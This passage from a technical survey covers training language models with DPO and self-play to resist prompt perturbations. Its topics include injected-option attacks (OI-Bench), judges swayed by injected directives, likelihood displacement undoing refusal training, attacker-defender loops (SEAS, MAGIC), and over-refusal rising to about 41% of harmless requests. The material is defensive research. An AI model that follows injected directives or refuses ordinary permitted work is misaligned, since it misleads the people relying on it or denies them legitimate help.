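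The distribution that minimizes the loss doesn't impose a ceiling either. Pan and colleagues' formula multiplies the reference probability by $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$. If a response is ten times as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones and $\beta$ is 0.1, that factor is $10^{10}$, enough for a one-in-a-million response to dominate responses that are equally common in both groups. The reference probability is never zero, because language models give every token some probability.

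The argument does identify a real weakness in the loss, which rewards relative gains in probability. Suppose a much stronger hint reduces the probability of D to 0.1% and raises that of C to 94.9%. If training then raises D to 1% and lowers C by the same amount, the loss on that pair falls from 0.693 to 0.584. In the original example, swapping the probabilities of C and D made the model right 60% of the time but lowered the loss only to 0.626. The loss therefore falls further for the model that is right only 1% of the time. Developers who train on unlikely chosen responses should measure how often the model gives those responses after training, and may need a longer run or an added supervised term on the chosen response.

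Sampling is the greater limitation. Pan and colleagues stress that DPO has no direct signal for good responses that are missing from the data, and sampling from the model in the same state would rarely produce a D under the strong hint. The model in its clean state, another model or a person can supply the missing responses.

When developers use outside responses, the results from *More is Less* and *CROCO* suggest taking both responses in a pair from the same source. For the strong hint, another model could answer the hinted question several times, and developers could pair a right answer with a wrong one. But the other model may make different mistakes, so the rejected responses may not include those the trained model makes.

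The prefix method from InCo-DPO offers a compromise, though the paper did not test it on perturbed prompts. A developer could take the first few tokens of a clean response and let the model finish it with the hint in the prompt. Most of the text would then be close to on-policy, and the opening might be enough to produce some right answers. Both chosen and rejected responses would need such openings, since a prefix found only in chosen responses would be another surface cue.

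## Labelling and filtering the pairs

After sampling the responses, a developer has to decide which ones are better and which pairs to keep. A poor labelling rule can bring back a surface cue that careful sampling had removed. OI-Bench is a useful example because both responses in each pair came from the perturbed model, and its labels measure resistance to the injected option regardless of whether the answer is right.

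### How OI-Bench labelled its responses

Liou and colleagues sorted responses into four classes. An *induced* response follows the injected option with little sign of doubt. An *influenced* response shows some resistance. In their example, the model works out the right answer to a physics question but then picks the injected option as "the safest bet". An *ignoring* response answers the question without mentioning the option. An *explicit rejection* calls the option a trick and then answers the question. They used responses from the last two classes as the chosen responses for DPO.

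Three models (Grok, Olmo-3-32B-Think and GPT-OSS-120B) labelled each response, and the majority label counted. Fleiss' kappa was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If the four classes were equally common, two judges would agree on about 69% of responses. Since no response received three different labels, all three judges would then agree on about 53% and split two to one on the rest. Confusing *influenced* with *ignoring* moves a response to the other side of a pair, but many of the splits may be harmless, such as those between *induced* and *influenced*. Liou and colleagues don't report how often the judges agreed on which side a response belonged to, which matters more for DPO.

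The judged pool covered nine models. Liou and colleagues left out Grok-4.1 so that Grok would not favour its own responses, and they left out two GPT models because they could not read those models' reasoning. The models differed widely in how often they resisted. Under threats, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the injected option 1.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose it 40.4% of the time. Each model's writing style could therefore help to predict the label.

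From the 426,387 labelled responses, the researchers drew 5,816 explicit rejections and 1,496 ignoring responses for the preferred side, and 5,816 induced and 1,496 influenced responses for the other. They don't say whether the two responses in a pair came from the same model or answered the same question under the same directive. They drew the directive in each training prompt at random from the 16 types. They also put it at a random position among the options, which keeps the model from simply learning to avoid the last one.

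They trained one version of Qwen3-8B on these pairs with DPO and another with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, using GPT-OSS-120B to score the model's new responses. The table shows accuracy without an injected option and the attack success rate, which here is the share of right answers that became wrong when the option was added. In HelpSteer2, the model picks the better of two responses, and in ToolE it picks one of ten tools.

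| Training | OI-Bench accuracy (%) | OI-Bench attack success (%) | HelpSteer2 accuracy (%) | HelpSteer2 attack success (%) | ToolE accuracy (%) | ToolE attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 18.3 | 70.2 | 17.8 | 71.1 | 13.0 |
| DPO | 75.1 | 15.4 | 72.2 | 12.2 | 71.7 | 8.7 |
| PPO | 79.3 | 14.3 | 69.5 | 10.3 | 72.6 | 4.7 |

Both methods helped, more on the two new tasks than on the 652 held-out OI-Bench questions. But the OI-Bench rates are hard to interpret. The injected option left the untrained model's accuracy almost unchanged (73.6% with it), so about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of the apparent attack success may be ordinary sensitivity to any change in the prompt. Adding a harmless fifth option would have shown how often answers change without an attack.

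It is also unclear whether the models learned judgement or a stock phrase. Explicit rejections made up 80% of the preferred responses. If all of them call the option a trick and no other responses do, a rule based only on that remark would label 90% of the training responses correctly. PPO rewarded the remark directly. An explicit rejection received a reward of 1 and an ignoring response 0.33, with 0.1 added if the response included reasoning and 1 subtracted if it did not. Liou and colleagues told the judge to disregard correctness, so a response could receive the full reward for calling the option a trick and then giving a wrong answer. An invariant model would not make the remark, because its response to the clean question doesn't contain it.

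The results show that the models learned more than a phrase, since attack success depends on the final answer. But the training and the tests used the same 16 directives, so the models may have learned to recognize their wording. Testing with new directives would help settle this. Questions whose correct option sounds like an instruction would also help, because a model that has learned to denounce such options would get them wrong.

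### When every response is bad

If a strong perturbation leaves no right answers to choose, the developer could instead prefer a bad response to a worse one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the difference in quality within a pair can improve a model even when neither response is better than what the model already produces.

Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before it was trained to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. This training raised its average to 63.4, even though no judge checked the pairs and the larger Qwen model averaged 57.5, about the same as Tülu before training. By comparison, the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0. In another experiment, supervised training on weak responses lowered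 Llama-3.1-8B's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same weak pairs raised it to 64.5.

A smaller experiment shows why this can work and why it is risky. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote about six bold section headings per response. Geng and colleagues built pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. Supervised training on the three-heading responses reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond both examples. It could also exaggerate a small but consistent difference in tone between chosen and rejected responses.

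Geng and colleagues also prove, for a simple classifier, that learning from two weak teachers usually improves a stronger student. The proof requires the teachers' errors to be mostly unrelated to the student's, but responses sampled from the model itself share its errors. Errors that are equally common in the chosen and rejected responses cancel, but DPO would reinforce any that are more common in the chosen ones.

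Later studies are less favourable. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B on preference datasets with the same prompts but different responses. Pairs drawn from many models and ranked by a judge raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Pairs that always preferred the response from the larger of two models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. In the pairs from two Qwen3 models, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time. Pairs from two OLMo 2 models had almost no length difference and still did poorly, so length can't be the whole explanation. When the label depends only on which model wrote the response, any habit that differs between the two models predicts the label, as with unchecked cross-state pairs.

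Lee, Zhou and colleagues tested how much the correctness of the answers contributes to the gain from training in *Decomposing the Delta* (2026). They used Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems to train Nemotron-8B, which initially scored about 71.1%. Training it to prefer right solutions to wrong ones raised its score to 73.0%, and training it on pairs of two wrong solutions raised it to 71.9%. Even training it to prefer wrong solutions to right ones raised the score. Higher scores after training are therefore weak evidence that the labels were right, so a developer should also train on reversed labels as a control. In one of Geng and colleagues' experiments, reversing the labels turned a gain of 0.4 points into a loss of 0.7.

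None of these studies perturbed the prompts. Their results suggest that a relative label is enough when quality comes in degrees and the better response is a step towards a good one. It might help to label an influenced response that derives the right answer before giving in as better than an induced response that never considers it, although OI-Bench used both classes as dispreferred responses.

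A relative label isn't enough when a question has one right answer and neither response gives it. Suppose a strong hint leaves only As and Cs as responses to the inflation question. Preferring A to C teaches the model to avoid the option the hint names, but the loss has no term that makes D more likely. In the search and reasoning datasets of *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), checking the final answer could rank only 18% to 24% of the pairs. In most of the others, both answers were wrong. Among the pairs it could rank, labels based on model size were right 84% to 89% of the time on search tasks but only about 66% on reasoning tasks.

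### When the two responses are too alike

Training on pairs that differ in real quality can also make a model worse. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on pairs in which the chosen response came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Tülu got worse, and both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely, which the DPO loss allows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the likelihood of chosen responses *likelihood displacement* and investigate where the lost probability goes.

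The simplest experiments in "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" use a single prompt with one-word responses. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" became much more likely.

A toy version shows how this happens. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that token. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never at −2. DPO moves the internal state along the chosen vector minus the rejected one, which is −1 − (−2) = 1, the direction of Yes. A step of length 1 changes the three scores by 1, −1 and −2. If the probabilities of Yes, No and Never were 10%, 85% and 5%, they become 46%, 53% and 1%. The odds of No over Never have risen from 17 to 46, so the loss has fallen, but No has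 become less likely, and all the probability that No and Never lost has gone to Yes. (Real training also changes the token vectors, which works in favour of No.)

The same thing can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each harmful request in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled refusals as preferred over other responses, and a reward model broke ties. The pairs were on-policy, and both responses came from the clean model. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, even though the training was meant to increase it.

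To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\ \sum_{k'} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}} \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the model's final internal vector just before it writes each token. The score is high when the two responses' vectors have similar sums. In tests on general preference data, higher scores were associated with larger drops in the likelihood of the chosen responses. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the drop.

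Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores stopped refusal rates from dropping. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

These findings qualify the case for same-state pairs. Cancelling shared features helps when the remaining difference is the one the developer wants to teach, but if both responses refuse, that difference may be incidental wording. This risk is greatest on prompts where the model already resists the perturbation, because most of its responses there will be refusals or right answers.

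Later work mostly changes the loss instead of the data. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found that ordinary DPO lowered the log-likelihood of chosen responses by 11.9 and that of rejected responses by 26.4 in a small model, Pythia-410M. They weakened the push against a rejected response once it became very unlikely. With this change, the log-likelihood of chosen responses rose by about 1.2, but the margin between chosen and rejected responses grew less. Adding a supervised term to the loss is simpler but needs careful tuning. *Rethinking DPO* calculates that, at common settings, this term pulls on the chosen response at least ten times as hard as the DPO term.

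*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that difficult pairs are worth keeping if the training method handles them properly. It also shows that fixing displacement can lower performance. On general preference data, adding a supervised term roughly halved Llama-3-8B's scores on both measures reported, from 9.4 to 4.3 and from 16.8 to 8.5. For perturbed pairs with a clear right answer, discarding ties is still the safer choice, because it removes the type of pair that caused the damage in the refusal experiment.

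### Judges that react to the wrong things

Many developers use a language model as the judge, and the perturbation may mislead the judge too. Liou and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2 by having models compare two responses while a third option contained an injected directive. Threats turned 28.4% of Qwen3-8B's correct verdicts and 9.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's into wrong ones. The researchers did not run this test on the three models that labelled the OI-Bench responses.

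A judge's switch from a wrong answer to the right one can still show that the judge is unreliable. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes a Qwen3 judge that compared two programs and chose the wrong one. Given a prompt that favoured the other program, it switched to the right one and gave a coherent explanation. The programs were the same both times, so checking the judge against known answers under a single prompt would not have shown that its choice depended on the prompt.

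Several tests exist that a developer could run on a judge before using its labels. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) adds a statement that most people prefer the worse response, or moves that response to the first position. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attaches irrelevant notes, for example that an expert wrote one response or that it dates from 1950. A sound judge would give the same verdict with or without these changes. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also checks whether the judge's reasoning mentions the note when the verdict changes. If it does not, the developer cannot learn the real cause from the explanation.

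A judge that labels most pairs correctly can still strengthen a surface cue. In the earlier hedging example, only the wrong response hedges in 19% of same-state pairs, and only the right response hedges in 4%. Suppose a judge always prefers the response without hedging when exactly one of the two hedges, and otherwise chooses correctly. It mislabels only 4% of the pairs, but the rejected response is now the only one that hedges in 23% of pairs, and the chosen response is never the only one that does. The mean difference on this feature therefore grows from −0.15 to −0.23. The developer should check whether the judge's errors have something in common, as well as how many there are.

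Hiding the perturbation from the judge removes some of the risk. The judge needs only the clean question and the response to assess correctness. Hiding it doesn't work when the judge has to decide whether an injected instruction influenced the response, or when the response repeats the instruction.

### A filtering procedure

The most reliable first step is to check each response against a reference answer where one exists, as RemoteShield did. For a model that assesses actions in a graphical interface from screenshots taken before and after them, *Q-Reflector* (2026) sampled five responses to each input. Responses whose final verdict matched a checked label became candidates for the chosen side, and those with the opposite verdict became candidates for the rejected side. After truncated, badly formatted and duplicate responses were removed, 880 inputs yielded 559 pairs. A right verdict can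 still come with a wrong explanation, as *Q-Reflector* warns, so developers who care about the reasoning need to check it separately. Developers should also record which prompts produced no pair, since these may include the ones on which the attack works best.

Next, the developer should match the length and style of the two responses in each pair. The chosen response should be the longer one in about half of the pairs. A limit on the length ratio, such as the 1.5 in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, does not ensure this by itself, because the chosen response could still be 1.4 times as long as the rejected one in every pair. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that models trained on pairs with a length bias write much longer responses. The developer should balance hedges, apologies, formatting and remarks about tricks in the same way.

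A common filter drops pairs when the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses are unusually far apart, as Zhang and colleagues did in their work on noisy images. This filter needs care with perturbed pairs because it could remove the pairs most useful for training. For example, under the strong hint that gives C 94.9% and D 0.1%, the right answer, D, would be about 950 times less likely than the wrong answer, C.

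The third step is to drop near-duplicate responses across the dataset and pairs whose two responses do the same thing, such as both refusing or both giving the same letter on a multiple-choice question. The CHES score can then rank the remaining pairs by how similar their two responses are. The developer should calculate it with the perturbed prompt, because the score uses the model's internal vectors, which depend on the prompt, and DPO will train on that prompt.

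Finally, the developer can train a simple classifier to predict the label from surface features alone. Curci and colleagues show how well a single feature can do this. If it appears in a share $p_w$ of chosen responses and $p_l$ of rejected ones, and the two responses are independent draws, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_w - p_l \rvert$$

Several weak features can add up to a strong cue. Curci and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell chosen from rejected responses to mathematics problems using 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks. They kept all responses to a prompt on the same side of the train-test split, so the classifier could not benefit from having seen the prompt. It ranked a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and every time for another.

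The developer should run the classifier separately for each type of perturbation. If hedging were 30 points more common in chosen responses to jailbreaks and 30 points less common in chosen responses to injected instructions, the overall difference could be zero. Within each type, whether a response hedges would still predict its label 65% of the time, and the model can easily tell the two types apart.

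The earlier linear-separability test could not distinguish style from the difference that the pairs were meant to teach. Restricting the classifier to a list of surface features avoids this problem. If the restricted classifier still does well, its weights show which features to balance before trying again. A result no better than chance rules out only simple combinations of the listed features. For pairs like those in OI-Bench, the list should include which model wrote each response and whether the response calls an option a trick.

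## Repeating the process through self-play

Even well-filtered pairs become outdated, because training on them changes which perturbations work. If training brings D back to 80% on the hinted inflation question, the same as on the plain one, the developer can still sample wrong answers under the hint, but they will be mistakes the model also makes without it. New pairs from that question would then teach the model about inflation and saving rather than about hints.

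In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly attack prompts lose effectiveness as the target model is trained. They trained one language model to write attack prompts and another to resist them, and kept every version of both. The first attacker's prompts succeeded 54.9% of the time against the original target, and 16.4%, 6.3% and 3.1% of the time against the target after one, two and three rounds of training. If every prompt had the average success rate, five samples per prompt would include both a safe and an unsafe response for 93% of prompts with the original target, but only 15% after three rounds. Real rates vary between prompts, which lowers both figures.

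The remedy is to repeat the process with each updated model. In each round, the developer searches for perturbations that mislead the current model, samples several responses under each one, labels the responses, and trains on the resulting pairs. The developer must also choose whether to keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest version.

Researchers call two procedures self-play. In one, the model is trained against its own earlier responses to the same prompts, so the perturbations don't change. In the other, an attacker learns to write new prompts as the defender improves, which renews the perturbations.

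### Competing with earlier responses

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced the best-known version of the first procedure, SPIN. It starts from a dataset of human-written responses. As *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) explains, the human response is always the chosen one, and the rejected one comes from the previous version of the model, $\pi_t$. The loss is the DPO loss with $\pi_t$ as the reference:

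$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}},\; y' \sim \pi_t}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

After each round, the newly trained model replaces $\pi_t$ both as the source of rejected responses and as the reference.

The process converges only when the model's distribution matches that of the human data, $p_{\text{data}}$. Pan and colleagues' formula for the DPO minimum shows why:

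$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When the two distributions are equal, the ratio is one and nothing changes, but the rounds don't necessarily approach this fixed point. If $g_t$ is the difference between the model's log-odds for two responses and the human data's, the formula gives $g_{t+1} = (1 - 1/\beta)\,g_t$. With $\beta = 1$, the difference disappears in one round. With $\beta = 0.1$, a round trained all the way to the minimum would reverse the sign of the difference and make it nine times as large. Real training stops well before the minimum, so SPIN depends on early stopping as well as on its loss.

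The human data also limits how good the model can become, as the SPIN paper acknowledges. SPIN's pairs pose a further problem for robustness, because SPIN samples neither response under attack and the source of a response always predicts its label. Pairs built the same way, with the dataset's response chosen and the model's own rejected, gave the highest average attack success in *More is Less*. This source cue is strongest in the first round and should fade as the model's writing approaches the human text.

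Clean responses would be a better target than human ones. A developer could store responses to the plain question, sample new rejected responses to the hinted question in each round, and score both on the hinted question. The fixed point would then be the original clean distribution, with D at 80%. On-policy consistency training has the same target. No study described here has tested this version.

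Self-play preference optimization, or SPPO, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no human responses. The current model writes several responses to a prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. The ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)$$

where $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a random response from the current model, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Training approximates this update by minimizing

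$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2$$

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes SPPO as an adaptation of the multiplicative weights algorithm, a standard way to find equilibria in games. At a fixed point, every response the model still gives wins half of its comparisons with the model's other responses.

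Suppose a judge of the hinted inflation question always prefers a right answer to a wrong one and otherwise picks at random. If the model answers D, the right answer, 30% of the time, a D response wins 85% of its comparisons and a wrong one wins 35%. With $\eta = 2$, three ideal rounds raise D to 54%, 76% and 90%, and further rounds move it towards 100%. SPPO therefore shifts the model towards whichever answer the judge prefers. Nothing in the method stops D from rising past the clean model's 80%, so even on perturbed prompts, where its pairs would be same-state, SPPO would train the model for accuracy rather than invariance.

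Related and later methods mostly try to make the process more stable. Nash-MD and IPO-MD, for example, compare the model with a mixture of itself and the reference model. A 2025 method called optimistic Nash policy optimization splits each update into two steps, which improves the theoretical rate of convergence.

### Training an attacker alongside the model

The simplest attacker-defender method changes only the prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, took both responses from HH-RLHF, so neither came from the defender, under attack or otherwise. For each prompt, the attacker wrote eight variants $x'$, each with the score

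$$R(x') = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{def}}(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_{\text{def}}(y_w \mid x')} - c\,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x')}$$

The score is high when the variant makes the defender favour the rejected response. With $c = 1$, the variant with the highest DPO loss scores highest. The highest-scoring variant replaced the original prompt in the defender's pair. The highest- and lowest-scoring variants formed a preference pair for the attacker, which was also trained with DPO.

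On Mistral-7B, the success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 56.3% to 32.5% with ordinary DPO, 31.3% with a fixed attacker and 11.3% with a trained one. The success rate of an attack that searches for misleading strings of tokens fell from 67.5% to 58.8%, 55.0% and 41.3% respectively. Training the attacker therefore accounted for most of the improvement over DPO. Llama-3-8B was already much safer and improved less.

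The setting $c = 0.2$ is less well supported. It gave the defender an 83.3% win rate for harmlessness against the original model, but 0.1 and 0.4 each gave 71.7%. With only 60 test prompts, chance could produce a difference of that size.

Diao and colleagues instead used same-state pairs. In each round, they built 5,000 seed prompts, sampled five attacks from each, and sampled five responses to each attack. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled the resulting 125,000 responses. Each pair for the target model had a safe response as the chosen one and an unsafe response to the same attack as the rejected one. For the attacker, the chosen prompt was one that succeeded and the rejected prompt was one that failed. They trained both models with DPO, using each model's previous version as its reference.

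After three rounds, attack success on a fixed test set had fallen from 62.2% to 7.0%. The table shows how often each attacker succeeded against each version of the target.

| Attacker | Original target (%) | After round 1 (%) | After round 2 (%) | After round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| After round 1 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| After round 2 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 24.9 |
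| After round 3 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

Each new target resisted the old attacks well, but the newest attacker still beat the newest target 74% of the time. The target had learned to resist only the attacks it had seen and others like them. Testing on the fixed test set alone would have made the target look much more robust.

Reinforcement learning allows the attacker and defender to change during training instead of between large batches. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both roles. It rewrote a harmful or harmless request as an attack and then answered the attack, with its reasoning in each role hidden from the other. The defender's responses came from the perturbed state, but each received its own reward, so there were no preference pairs. On one set of adversarial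 prompts, the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.2% to 50.5% after training with fixed attacks and to 37.2% after self-play. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, argue that opposite goals interfere with each other when one set of weights has to serve both. They trained two separate models in turn, freezing one while updating the other. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same attack and gives each one the advantage

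$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the response's reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This extends the same-state comparison from a pair to a group, and it has the same limitation. If every response in the group is equally safe, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from them.

*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) uses that limitation to choose what to train on. It trains an attacker together with a tool-using agent, and gives more weight to tasks on which the agent's rewards vary more. For a task that the agent either passes or fails, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the chance of passing. This is greatest when the agent passes half of the time, so attacks that the agent has learned to resist almost every time automatically lose weight.

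Paulus and colleagues came closest to keeping preference pairs up to date. For each request, the attacker wrote two disguised versions, and the defender answered each version twice. A judge compared the two answers to the same version against the original request instead of the disguised one, so the disguise was less likely to mislead it. The defender then trained on these pairs with DPO. Both answers in a pair were sampled under the same attack, as in *SEAS*, but the pairs were new at every step.

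They also avoided giving the attacker the exact opposite of the defender's goal, because if any bad answer counts as a success, an attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish. Their attacker's goal was instead to get helpful answers to harmful requests and evasive answers to harmless ones.

Training Qwen2.5-7B reduced the success rates of two attacks that repeatedly rewrite a request from 45.0% and 48.8% to 7.2% and 10.0%. A search for misleading strings of tokens, which the method was not designed to resist, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. Paulus and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time, and the table shows the resulting success rates for three sets of fixed attacks.

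| Version | HarmBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | DAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Newest weights write all the text | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The last row concerns sampling. The full method sampled attacks and responses from a model whose weights were a moving average of recent ones, so the data was slightly off-policy. Strictly on-policy sampling did much worse, and Paulus and colleagues suggest that it overfits to recent changes in the model. Training the attacker helped, but less than sampling from averaged weights or comparing responses directly. This test used fixed attacks, which may understate the value of training the attacker.

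### What repeated rounds do to the DPO solution

Each round changes the responses available for pairing. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out when this changes the DPO solution. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the developer draws both responses. At the minimum of the loss, the implicit rewards satisfy

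$$\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij} = \sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) \quad \text{for every } i$$

The left side is how often response $i$ beats a sampled response, and the right side is how often the model's implicit rewards predict it will. DPO matches these averages, not each comparison. If the judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, one set of rewards fits every comparison and the solution is the same for any $\mu$ that includes every response. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the only case in which sampling makes no difference.

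A strong attack can make DPO favour refusals over safe, helpful answers, even if the judge stays the same, because more of the samples are harmful. Suppose a judge prefers a safe, helpful answer to a flat refusal 60% of the time. It prefers the refusal to a harmful answer 95% of the time, but the helpful answer to a harmful one only 70% of the time, because helpful and harmful answers look more alike. If 80% of the samples are harmful and the rest are split equally between refusals and helpful answers, DPO gives the refusal an implicit reward about 1.2 higher than the helpful answer's. If only 10% are harmful, the helpful answer's reward is about 0.3 higher.

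To study repeated rounds, Chen and colleagues let the reference model and the sampling distribution depend on the latest model. In the notation used here, where $\beta$ is the inverse of theirs, the DPO version is

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\alpha}\,\exp\big(\hat r(\mu_t)/\beta\big), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

Here $\alpha$ is how closely the reference follows the latest model, and $\lambda$ is the share of samples that come from it. The rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$.

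If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the implicit rewards are the same in every round. If the reference is fixed ($\alpha = 0$), every round has the same optimum, and repetition helps only by supplying examples that a finite dataset missed. If the reference is always the latest model ($\alpha = 1$), the rewards accumulate, and $T$ rounds have the same optimum as one round with $\beta/T$. Refreshing the reference therefore weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

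Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of consistently ordered preferences. If $\alpha = 1$, the model eventually gives only the top-ranked response. A fixed component in the reference prevents complete collapse, but the model can still come close when $\beta(1-\alpha)$ is small. Such a collapse would produce more correct answers to the inflation question than the clean model gives, but it could produce the same refusal every time on an open-ended request.

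Some preferences have no consistent order. A judge that weighs both safety and helpfulness might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. Starting near an equal mixture of the three, DPO then keeps circling it instead of settling whenever

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{16\,a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} \ge 1$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a fixed reference and only on-policy samples, preferences of about 54% to 46% are enough to cause this. With preferences of 60% to 40%, the on-policy share must stay below about 43% to avoid it. The paper's analysis of identity preference optimization reaches similar conclusions, and the ideal SPPO update corresponds to $\alpha = \lambda = 1$ in that analysis. So with cyclic preferences, the latest SPPO model can keep changing even though the average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

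These results assume complete training in every round and a fixed prompt, so they don't cover an attacker that changes the prompts. The experiments simulated the equations with four responses per prompt and did not train language models. In practice, it is still reasonable to keep a fixed component in the reference, mix in responses from other sources, and take smaller steps. The smoother sampling in Paulus and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this advice, although it uses a moving average of recent weights, which isn't quite the fixed source in the theory.

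### Failures and how to measure them

Attack success can fall during training because the defender has become safe or because the attacker has stopped finding new attacks. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks by tactic to tell the difference. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of attacks when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, but no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play. Only about 60% of the rewrites by the attacker trained against a fixed defender kept the original request's intent, so its high success rate was partly spurious.

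*CHASE* (2026) addresses this loss of intent by multiplying an attack's score for getting past the defender by its score for preserving the request, so an attack that fails on either scores zero. Training on the resulting attacks lowered the defender's average harmfulness score by 43.2% across five kinds of attack it had not seen. Tests with unseen attacks and tables of attackers against defenders, like the one from *SEAS*, are the best checks that the attacker is still improving.

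Attack success doesn't measure over-refusal. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on Mistral-7B, wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 20.0% to 29.3% with DPO and to 40.9% with the full method. The attacker's score has no term for preserving a prompt's meaning, so some of its "attacks" may have been harmless requests paired with refusals. Paulus and colleagues also trained on harmless requests, and Qwen still answered 94.4% of the harmless prompts written to look like attacks. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell much further, from 98.8% to 69.9%, although Paulus and colleagues describe their method as only slightly reducing compliance.

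Results from *MAGIC* show why the type of harmless prompt matters. After training without an attacker, Qwen2.5-7B answered 99.6% of ordinary harmless requests but only 49.6% of harmless requests written to look like attacks, because it had learned to refuse prompts in that style. After training with the full method, it answered 94.5% of the ordinary requests and 96.8% of the attack-like ones. Attack success was higher with the full method (19.8%, against 12.7% without an attacker), so the main benefit of the game was that the model got better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

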